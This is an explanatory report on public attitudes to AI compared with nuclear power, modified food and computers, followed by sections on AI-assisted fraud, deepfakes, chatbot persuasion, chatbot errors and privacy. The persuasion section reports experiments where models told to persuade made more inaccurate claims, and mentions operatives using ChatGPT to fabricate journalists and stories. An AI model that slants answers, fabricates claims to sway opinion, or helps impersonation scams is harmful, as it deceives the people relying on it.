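| Computers, to the 1990s | Partly | Obvious to many | Lost jobs and surveillance | Mostly local |
| Nuclear power | No | Electricity like any other | Cancer over a wide area, for generations | Decades, renewed by accidents |
| Modified food in Europe | Only with labels or separate supply | Hard to see | Illness and irreversible spread in nature | Decades, renewed by each approval |

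Radio gave listeners something they enjoyed every evening, which made warnings easy to ignore. But people could not tell nuclear electricity from other electricity, and genetically modified soya tasted the same as other soya. People who noticed no benefit had little reason to tolerate a risk, especially if they could not choose to avoid that risk and thought the damage might be permanent.

To last, opposition also needed events that revived it. Each proposed reactor or waste site gave campaigners a place to meet and a decision to fight, and each major accident brought in new supporters. In Europe, each application to approve a genetically modified crop also gave campaigners a decision to fight. A family that disliked radio had no similar decision to campaign against once most of its neighbours had bought sets.

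These are only a few cases, and several of the features occur together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. For example, Bauer found in 1995 that nuclear power differed from both computers and biotechnology on cost, state control and most of his other criteria. On that basis, one might have expected genetically modified food to face less opposition in Europe than it did.

The technology cannot be the whole explanation, because the same soya was received very differently in the United States. American farmers took it up quickly, and over 90% of their soya is now modified. Many American shoppers also had doubts about modified food, but there had been no comparable food scandal, regulators treated most modified crops much like ordinary ones, and shops seldom removed modified food. Europeans had recently learned to distrust official assurances about food, and their supermarkets and governments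 gave them ways to act on that distrust.

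## Is AI more disliked than earlier technologies were?

AI is less popular than computers, mobile phones or the internet were around the turn of the century, but not clearly less popular than nuclear power or genetically modified food were at their lowest points. The best evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's official opinion survey, which has asked Europeans much the same question about a changing list of technologies since 1991. American comparisons rely on scattered polls with different questions.

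### AI and nuclear power in the same survey

In autumn 2024, Eurobarometer interviewers asked about 26,500 people in the EU what effect each of nine technologies would have on "our way of life" in the next 20 years. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports that 55% expected AI to have a positive effect, the lowest share for any of the nine.

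Nuclear energy scored only one point higher than AI, and the same share, 35%, expected a negative effect from each. The AI figure comes from Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the company that carried out the survey. The nuclear figure comes from *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, a page by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

Views of nuclear energy varied much more between countries than views of AI did. In Austria 67% expected nuclear energy to have a negative effect, while in Czechia 77% expected a positive one. Romania was the only EU country where more people expected harm from AI (48%) than benefit (40%), and in Malta, the most favourable country, 69% expected benefit.

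The table compares eight of the nine technologies with earlier survey rounds. The 2010 figures come from Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010), a summary of that year's survey. The 2021 figures for solar energy and AI come from LINO's *Europeans strongly support science and technology* (2021), a news item from a Lithuanian research office. The other 2021 figures are calculated from the changes that the Commission reports.

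| Share expecting a positive effect | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy (2024: all renewables) | 87% | 92% | 87% |
| Computers and information technology | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology | 41% | 73% | 76% |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 59% | 71% | 73% |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 53% | 70% | 67% |
| Space exploration | 47% | 69% | 65% |
| Nuclear energy | 39% | 46% | 56% |
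| AI | not listed | 61% | 55% |

In 2021 AI was 15 points ahead of nuclear energy. By 2024 AI had lost six points and nuclear energy had gained ten, during a period when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices across Europe. Some of AI's decline may come from a change in method. Several countries had replaced face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires during the pandemic, and the Commission advises caution about trends for that reason. AI fell most in Luxembourg, Latvia and Ireland, which had all used a completely different method in 2021. France and Germany, where nuclear energy made two of its largest gains, used the same method in both years.

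However, the change in method probably does not fully explain the decline. Positive views of AI fell in 22 of the 27 member states, but the method had changed, wholly or partly, in only 15, so at least seven countries with an unchanged method also became less positive.

### The answer options changed

The table's figures for AI in 2024 and biotechnology in 2010 are not directly comparable, although AI's is slightly higher, because the possible answers changed. Respondents in 2010 had four: a positive effect, a negative effect, no effect or "don't know". The newer version has six, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *What Europeans think about science and technology*, a leaflet on the 2021 survey. It splits the positive and negative answers into "very" and "fairly", so people who only vaguely like a technology have a mild answer to choose.

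The new options seem to have raised the scores of technologies that few people had firm views on. The positive share for nanotechnology rose from 41% to 73% between 2010 and 2021, and 40% of respondents had answered "don't know" in 2010. The score for space exploration rose by 22 points, and in 2005 more than a third of Europeans had thought it would have no effect on their way of life. The scores for solar energy and computers, on which nearly everyone already had a view, each rose by only five points.

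These figures also reflect eleven years of real change, but it is hard to believe that a third of Europeans came round to nanotechnology in that time. AI would probably have scored below 55% with the old answer options. The safest comparison with biotechnology is therefore within the 2024 survey, where biotechnology scored 12 points higher than AI.

The name of a technology can also change its score. In the earlier surveys, half the respondents were asked about "biotechnology" and the other half about "genetic engineering". Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006) found in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* that optimism was eight points higher for "biotechnology". They suggest that "bio" sounds healthy and natural, while "engineering" sounds like tampering.

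### The index of optimism

The percentage of people who are optimistic about a technology can mislead when many have no opinion. In 2005, for example, more Europeans were optimistic about space exploration (44%) than about nanotechnology (40%), but nanotechnology had fewer pessimists (5% compared with 9%) and far more people who didn't know. To compare technologies fairly, Gaskell and colleagues use an index of optimism, which is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the percentage who gave any opinion, including those who expected no effect.

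Published summaries often omit the "no effect" answers, so the figures below use a simpler version that leaves out everyone in the middle:

index = (optimists − pessimists) ÷ (optimists + pessimists)

A score of 1 means everyone who took a side was optimistic, 0 means an even split, and −1 means everyone who took a side was pessimistic. In 2024, AI scored (55 − 35) ÷ (55 + 35), or about 0.22. Biotechnology's lowest score came from a survey published in April 2000, in which 41% expected biotechnology to improve their lives and 23% expected a negative effect (Agence France Presse, 2000). That gives (41 − 23) ÷ (41 + 23), or about 0.28.

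Most of the other figures in the next table come from Gaskell and colleagues. The 2010 figures are from Eurobarometer's description of that year's survey, and the 2021 figures for nuclear energy are from Greek City Times (2022).

| Technology and year of survey | Optimists | Pessimists | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and information technology, 2005 | 79% | 6% | 0.86 |
| Mobile phones, 2005 | 58% | 15% | 0.59 |
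| Biotechnology, 1991 | 50% | 11% | 0.64 |
| Biotechnology, 1999 | 41% | 23% | 0.28 |
| Biotechnology, 2010 | 53% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Nuclear energy, 2005 | 32% | 37% | −0.07 |
| Nuclear energy, 2021 | 46% | 46% | 0.00 |
| Nuclear energy, 2024 | 56% | 35% | 0.23 |
| AI, 2024 | 55% | 35% | 0.22 |

The difference between AI in 2024 and biotechnology in 1999 is too small to rank them. On the official index, which counts "no effect" answers, AI would score between 0.20 and 0.22. Biotechnology would score between 0.18 and 0.28, depending on how many of the 36% who took no side expected no effect and how many didn't know, so either technology could have the higher score. But the new answer options probably raised AI's score, so on identical questions AI might have scored clearly lower.

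AI is much further behind computers. Gaskell and colleagues found that optimism about computers was high and stable from 1991 to 2005, so the 2005 figure doesn't reflect a slow recovery from early hostility. The change in answer options can't plausibly explain the whole gap of more than 0.6, and it probably favoured AI anyway.

Nuclear energy has scored lower than AI did in 2024. Respondents were evenly split on it in 2021, when they had the same six options. In 2005, pessimists outnumbered optimists, even in France, which had the EU's largest civil nuclear programme.

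Biotechnology was also rated worse in some countries than in the EU as a whole. In Greece, its official index fell from 0.70 in 1991 to −0.33 in 1999. In the United Kingdom, it was 0.05 in 1999. In 2024, 55% of people in the UK expected AI to have a positive effect. Even if everyone else had expected a negative effect, the index for AI there would be 0.10.

### Modified food was less popular than AI

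Europeans judged medical biotechnology very differently from genetically modified food. In the 2005 survey, they tended to see both gene therapy and modified food as risky, but they supported gene therapy because they thought it useful and morally acceptable. Only 27% agreed that modified food should be encouraged. By 2010, according to Nanowerk, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by three to one, and no country had a majority in favor of it.

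The closest comparable question about AI, from 2024, asked about the wider use of AI and robots outside the workplace. Verian reports that 48% of Europeans supported this and 43% opposed it. For modified food, opponents outnumbered supporters three to one. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Europeans disliked modified food more than AI.

This comparison is slightly unfair to modified food because it sets one use of biotechnology against all uses of AI. A survey about deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings of events that never happened) would probably find much more dislike than a survey about AI as a whole.

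A general dislike of science does not explain the poor ratings of either technology. Gaskell and colleagues found no sign that opposition to modified food was part of any wider disenchantment. In 2024, 83% of EU citizens said that science and technology had a positive influence on society overall, so at least 28% held this view but did not expect AI to improve life. Still, people who believe in the benefits of science are more likely to think well of AI. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes in many countries, found that this belief was the most consistent predictor of views of AI among the factors it examined.

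### Americans and the early internet

Recent American polls are more negative about AI than the European survey of 2024. In ABC News' forced-choice poll from October 2026, 42% chose "good" and 57% chose "bad", which gives an index of −0.15. Some of the difference may come from the wording or from the two years between the surveys. In 2005, Americans were about as optimistic about computers as Europeans were, so they did not start out more hostile to digital technology.

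Polls from the 1990s also suggest that the public welcomed the internet more warmly than it has AI. PJ Media's *AI May Be Making Some of Us Rich* (2025), an article on a conservative website, cites a 1995 Pew poll in which 72% of respondents were comfortable with the new technology of the day. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman cited a 1999 Pew survey that found very positive views of computers and technology, especially among people already online. He was responding to Pew's remark, in a report on AI, that people often meet new technology with curiosity and scepticism. He argued that the hostility to AI goes well beyond ordinary scepticism.

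Krugman also cites a 2015 survey in which 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said they had a negative one. This is weaker evidence because it concerns companies, and people can enjoy a product while distrusting its maker. He adds that this goodwill had disappeared by 2022, when ChatGPT came out. AI therefore reached the public when the industry behind it was already unpopular, whereas the internet did not have that disadvantage in 1999.

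NBC News' *American attitudes about AI today mirror poll answers*, published in 2025, makes the opposite case. In NBC's poll that year, 74% of American adults had used an AI chat tool and 44% used one sometimes or often. The article compares this with an October 1998 Newsweek poll in which 38% used the internet at least once a week. By June 2000, 71% of adults had internet access, and three quarters of those, or about 53% of all adults, spent at least an hour a week online.

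These figures show that people took up AI tools about as readily as the internet, but they don't measure opinions of either. Many Americans use AI but dislike it. NBC's only close comparison of opinions is about children. In 1999, 48% of respondents told CBS News that being able to use the internet was not all that important for school-age children. In 2025, 47% told NBC that a school that banned AI would prepare its students better.

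The percentages match, but they measure different opinions. The first group thought children could do without the internet, while the second thought children would be better off if their school kept AI out. A fifth of frequent users of AI tools agreed with the second group. NBC acknowledged in its article that this may be a new level of caution about technology.

### Is AI "just the latest" technology?

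Gallup's *AI*, published in 2025, reports that Americans are evenly split on whether AI is like earlier technologies. Forty-nine per cent chose a statement calling AI "just the latest in a long line" of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% chose one calling it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society.

The survey question combines two issues, whether AI is unlike earlier technologies and whether it will do harm. No answer fits someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will do great good, or someone who thinks it is one more in a line of harmful technologies. In the same survey, majorities of Americans expected AI to affect society more than the internet has (56%) and more than the telephone has (52%). But a person can expect large effects without expecting bad ones, so the even split in answers to the question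 may understate how many people see AI as something new.

Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% called AI just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as use spreads. But the gap could equally arise because people who already like AI are more likely to use it every day.

Evidence from earlier technologies is mixed on whether familiarity leads to acceptance. In 2005, Europeans who had heard of nanotechnology or gene therapy were more positive about them than people who had not. Having heard of genetically modified food made no significant difference to support for it. Familiarity may help a technology when its benefits become clear as people learn more about it, and European shoppers had found few benefits in modified food.

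### A boom without much enthusiasm

William Quinn, who teaches finance at Queen's University Belfast and co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, thinks the hostility to AI may be unique. He told the New York Times in 2026 that he couldn't remember a boom with "such active hostility to it" (reprinted in the Star as *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, 2026). He said that people usually find new technology exciting, and gave electricity, bicycles and cars as examples of inventions that aroused both fear and hope.

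The lack of enthusiasm that Quinn describes fits the American polls, and the article gives a possible reason for it. Ordinary people could join earlier booms, or at least imagine joining them, by heading for the California goldfields or starting a website. Few can start an AI company, and most first encounter AI as a feature someone else added to their email or web browser.

But Quinn compares AI with other investment booms, and the public also wanted most of the technologies that investors rushed to buy. His examples don't include nuclear power and genetically modified food, which met the most lasting opposition. Krugman's evidence is similarly limited because it only covers information technology. Public hostility to AI looks like a sharp break if AI is compared only with computers, but much less unusual if it is compared with all the technologies that governments and companies have promoted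 as vital to the future.

AI is almost certainly less popular in the United States than nuclear power is now, and it may be less popular than nuclear power was at a low point in the 1980s and 1990s. Bisconti Research has asked Americans about nuclear energy every year since 1983, and the World Nuclear Association reports that about half favoured it in the 1980s and 1990s. By 2024 three quarters did. In 2026, 42% called AI good for society. But Bisconti asks whether people favour nuclear energy as "one of the ways" to provide electricity, which is easier to agree with than the claim that a technology is good for society, so the small gap between AI and nuclear power in the earlier decades is not conclusive.

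### Comparing technologies of different ages

Nobody polled the public when electric light or the first cars appeared. Quinn's view that people were excited about them is based on other evidence, such as what people bought and what newspapers printed. That view may well be right, but no one can say what percentage of people were excited.

Even where polls exist, they began at different stages of each technology's life. Eurobarometer first included nuclear energy in this series in 1999, more than 40 years after the first power stations opened and 13 years after the Chernobyl accident. Computers were already common in offices when the series first covered them in 1991. It included AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, and again in 2024, when chatbots were still new to most people. AI's 2024 score may be an early low point or part of a longer decline.

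Biotechnology is the closest match to AI in timing, because pollsters began asking about it in 1991, five years before modified soya reached Europe in quantity. Between 1991 and 1999, the share of optimists fell by nine percentage points and the share of pessimists doubled. Opinion then recovered, and by 2005, 52% were optimists and 12% were pessimists, roughly the same balance as in 1991. Gaskell and colleagues wonder whether news of medical breakthroughs had replaced the argument about crops in people's minds.

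Europeans became more hopeful about biotechnology, but their support for genetically modified food did not recover. In many countries it fell between 2002 and 2005 to below its 1996 level. If a popular medical use of AI came to dominate the news, people could likewise become more hopeful about AI without changing their minds about its most controversial uses. Public opinion of nuclear energy took much longer to recover. In 2021, more than 60 years after the first nuclear power stations opened, Europeans were still evenly divided about it.

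## Why do people connect AI with fraud and false information?

Fraud and false information are among the reasons people most often give for disliking AI, but they cover at least three separate worries: phone calls from criminals using cloned voices, fabricated videos of politicians, and chatbots that get facts wrong. Pollsters often combine these in one question. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create "fake content", a term that could cover both impersonating a bank official to commit fraud and faking a video of a president.

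The European Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global challenges in new EU survey* reports that 75% of people in Ireland were highly worried about AI-generated fakes in November 2025. Nearly the same share were highly worried about disinformation in general (76%), weak safeguards for personal data (74%) and the power of a few large firms over social media (73%). Because these figures are so close, the worry about AI fakes probably reflects general unease about the internet as much as a specific view of AI.

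### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning scam works because people treat a familiar voice as proof of who is calling. The criminal uses software to imitate someone the victim loves and calls with news of an accident or an arrest. A poor phone line and the sound of crying hide small flaws in the imitation, and personal details found online make the story more convincing. The caller demands money immediately and gives a reason to keep the matter secret, so the victim doesn't call the real person and discover the lie.

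Most Americans have little confidence that they could detect AI-made content, according to a Pew survey (Kennedy, 2025, *How would Americans react if they learned AI was used*). They seem to be right about voices. In experiments published in 2025 by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, listeners took an AI clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they recognised the AI voices only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

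These listeners did not know the speakers, and a parent might notice something wrong that a stranger would miss. But the listeners were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake, advantages that a frightened parent would not have.

Criminals also imitate colleagues. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes.

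### What the fraud figures can attribute to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
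|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363m | $13m | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The best-known AI scam is a call from a fake relative in trouble, which the FBI calls a distress scam. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, a very small share of all reported AI-related losses. Investment fraud made up 71% of those losses. Criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations with possible investors, each worded differently, and make videos in which celebrities or company bosses seem to recommend a scheme.

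The real losses to AI-assisted fraud are probably higher than $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that IC3 applied the AI label only when the complainant mentioned AI. A victim who never suspected that a chatbot had written the scammer's messages would not have mentioned it. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that people also often don't report fraud at all.

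But the label can also exaggerate AI's role. Someone who lost money in a scheme that promised profits from "AI trading" might well have mentioned AI even if the criminals didn't use any. The figures also can't show how many of these victims would have fallen for a scam without AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is partly because AI-related complaints include a much higher proportion of investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, so the gap alone doesn't show that AI makes scams more effective. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 in AI-related cases and $118,500 overall, a much smaller relative difference.

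Online fraud was also growing fast before criminals had chatbots. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period. Reported losses from investment fraud grew by 44% in 2024 and 32% in 2025. These figures do not yet clearly show that AI is accelerating fraud.

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, recorded $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from over $12 billion the year before. This total can't be added to the FBI's because some victims report to both, and it doesn't show how much of the fraud involved AI. The FTC reports that imposter scams cost $3.5 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2020. AI voice imitation could help with many of these scams, but some of the costliest begin with a fake bank security alert, which a criminal can write without AI.

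### Political fakes

AI-made political advertising was rare in the United States in 2024 but common by the November 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 campaign, compared with $50,000 worth in 2024. These figures come from *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

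Other counts have also risen. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that 24% of the fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published during the study period involved confirmed or suspected AI content. About one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

These figures measure how much AI content exists, and most of them include content that doesn't deceive anyone. AI-written web pages can be accurate, and some AI advertisements are obvious caricatures. Full Fact's 24% is a share of the claims its staff chose to check, so it doesn't show how common AI fakes are among everything people read.

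### Does a larger supply of fakes matter?

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that AI-generated misinformation matters much less than people fear. Making more misinformation would increase its spread only if people wanted more than they could find, or if producers were struggling to make enough. They see no evidence of either. False stories are already plentiful, cheap to make and usually free to read, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, makes up most of the readership. People's attention is also limited, so most additional fakes will go unseen.

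They make a similar argument about the quality of misinformation. Photoshop could produce convincing fakes long before AI, and many successful deceptions are cruder, such as a real photograph with a false caption. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to boost the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

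The 2024 elections mostly supported their view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But Calvet-Bademunt of the campaign group The Future of Free Speech reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the European elections it studied.

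Those elections were a fairly weak test, because campaigns used much more AI in 2026. But the $137 million spent on AI advertisements that year doesn't prove that they changed many votes. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. AI-made advertisements have to overcome the same voter loyalties as other advertisements.

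The argument about demand is weaker when people don't choose what they see. Campaigns pay to show advertisements to voters who didn't look for them. Scammers call people who don't want to hear from them, and can make good money even if nearly everyone hangs up. Simon, Altay and Mercier don't claim otherwise, and they warn that alarm about misinformation could distract from scams and identity theft.

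Fakes can also reach people who read only reputable news. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. The number of stories was tiny, but they reached readers who were not particularly drawn to misinformation.

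### Chatbots that argue

Simon, Altay and Mercier also rely on the general finding that political persuasion is difficult. Most of the research behind it concerns advertisements and other one-way messages, whereas a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on 76,977 British adults in three experiments. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and they compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

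A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to information about the person added less than one point, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about personalised misinformation. Conversation was much more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

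The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when they told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. The models don't seem to have been more persuasive because their claims were false. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it persuaded no more people. The number of factual claims a model made mattered most for persuasion, and models that made more of them got more of them wrong.

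AI's persuasive effects can last for months, though in a much weaker form. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than a group of people including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of the persuader's information was wrong.

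All of these people had agreed to take part in a paid study. Few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot, but voters may ask one for information. In a survey of Americans cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot. A chatbot that slanted its answers could influence people who didn't intend to argue about politics. The experiments show that this is possible, but they don't show that any company is doing it.

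### Dismissing real recordings

Convincing fakes also help dishonest people deny the truth, because real recordings are easier to dismiss when the public knows that recordings can be faked. This advantage is called the "liar's dividend." In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit.

The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a danger to voters' trust in news and political material. Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reports that experts similarly fear voters will start to doubt what is real. People can develop this doubt even if a fake has never fooled them.

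Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that the tactic can work but doubt that it depends on AI. By 2017, Trump had already questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted about groping women. In their view, whether people accept such a denial depends mainly on which party they support and how much they already trust the person making it.

Experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, with more than 15,000 American adults, found that politicians gained support by dismissing a real scandal as misinformation when participants had read about it, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before AI could make realistic video cheaply, so denying video evidence may work better now.

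People may already be too sceptical of news. Simon and Altay cite a combined analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at recognising false news, but they were more likely to disbelieve true stories than to believe false ones. Constant warnings about deepfakes could make people doubt true stories even more.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

Chatbots also give people false information when nobody is trying to deceive them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of Americans got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. Of those who ever got news this way, 57%, or about one in five American adults, said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure reflects only the errors they noticed,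 and they may occasionally have mistaken accurate information for errors.

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. One answer in five had major problems with accuracy. The assistants have since improved, so these rates may be out of date.

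Simon, Altay and Mercier set such errors aside in 2023 because they saw no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society. AI has since become part of ordinary web searches. In August 2026, 77% of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they saw them often or extremely often (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). People can now read an AI's mistake without choosing to use AI and without anyone sharing it.

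The errors should be compared with what people would otherwise have read. In tests by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected common conspiracy theories about elections. But most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, according to Ahmed, who worked on the tests. Asking a chatbot is therefore a bad way to check whether a picture is real.

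### Composite photographs and begging letters

Political fakes are much older than AI. In 1950, supporters of a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Maryland distributed a newspaper with a picture that appeared to show his opponent, Millard Tydings, listening closely to Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. Someone had made it by joining two photographs. Tydings lost, although nobody can say how many votes he lost because of the picture. The advertisement with Hillary Clinton uses the same trick, and AI has mainly made it quicker and added movement and sound.

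Online fraud has changed more. Early email scams, such as those promising a share of a Nigerian fortune, copied letters that swindlers had been mailing since the nineteenth century. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received a few thousand complaints a month when it opened in 2000, according to PPC Land. It now receives nearly 3,000 a day.

Scam emails cost almost nothing to send, but the swindler had to write to each person who replied. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that this was why the emails told such absurd stories. They put off sceptical readers at the start, so the swindler spent time only on the most trusting. Chatbots remove much of that work. A criminal who can hold thousands of conversations at once can send a believable first message and pursue people who would have deleted the old emails.

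Imitating the voice of someone the victim knows is newer still. Swindlers could always claim to be a grandson in trouble, and some succeeded by mumbling or crying, but few could reproduce a particular grandson's voice. Cheap software has made that practical, so recognising a voice, which people have always relied on without thinking, is no longer a reliable check. Banks can block suspicious payments and families can agree on a password, but both require people to accept that a voice they recognise may belong to somebody else.

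## Why is AI seen as a threat to privacy?

In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of American adults thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% thought it would make it more secure. Another 10% expected little difference and 16% were unsure. The same respondents were much less one-sided about AI's effect on society. Their answers about security may be lopsided partly because few people know that banks and email services use AI to detect fraud and break-ins.

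Medical records cause somewhat less alarm. Yam and colleagues reported in October 2026, in results published by Pew, that about half of Americans expected AI to make patients' health information less secure, and many were unsure.

Many people also feel they have little or no say in how AI is used. *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports a Pew finding that 53% of adults feel they have "not too much" control, or none, over the use of AI in their healthcare. The headline slightly overstates the finding, since "not too much" is more than none. In an earlier Pew survey about daily life in general, 57% felt they had little or no control over how AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control (*Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*).

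None of these questions specifies what AI would do with the information. There are at least four possibilities, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

### Personal data in training

Developers train AI models on text and images copied in bulk from the web, and some of that material is personal. In 2022 a Californian artist who works under the name Lapine searched LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. She found photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. She had signed a form allowing their use only in her medical file.

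Deleting such a picture from the web does not remove whatever a model has already learned from it. Models usually learn general patterns but can also memorise particular passages. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites Stanford and Yale researchers who got leading models to reproduce thousands of words from their training data.

### Stored conversations

People tell chatbots things they would not post online, and the companies keep much of it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on customers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside the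 chatbot.

How long companies keep chats depends on settings that few people look at. Anthropic kept them for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google kept them for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had read them. Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details before training. Business customers' data, unlike consumers', was generally left out of training unless they agreed to include it.

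Companies might not do everything these policies allow. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared five chatbots in 2026 and found no "landscape of abuse", but he complained that users can't tell what happens to their words. At at least two of the companies, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer overrode the user's opt-out from training for that whole conversation, with no warning. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and past chats can influence which ads a user sees.

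All five companies in his study promise in some form not to sell user data, but data can reach outsiders without a sale. The Decision Lab's *Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Davis, in which researchers typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen of the chatbots shared data with at least one outside company.

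Some conversations with AI have also become public by accident. In 2025, people found other users' ChatGPT conversations through web searches. Those users had created a link to share a chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it, apparently often without understanding what the box meant. OpenAI withdrew the feature after a public backlash.

### Facts that nobody disclosed

AI can also work out personal details that people never mentioned. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models Reddit comments and asked for each writer's location, age, income and other traits. In one of their examples, a commuter complains of getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". The writer names no city, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly guessed that the writer lived there. Across all the traits, its first guess was right about 85%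 of the time.

That rate would be lower for a random Reddit user, because the researchers could only score traits that a careful human reader had also inferred. The larger change is in cost, which they estimated was about 100 times lower for the model than for a person. Opting out of training and never typing an address into a chatbot give no protection against this, because all the clues are in things people willingly published.

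### Cheaper surveillance

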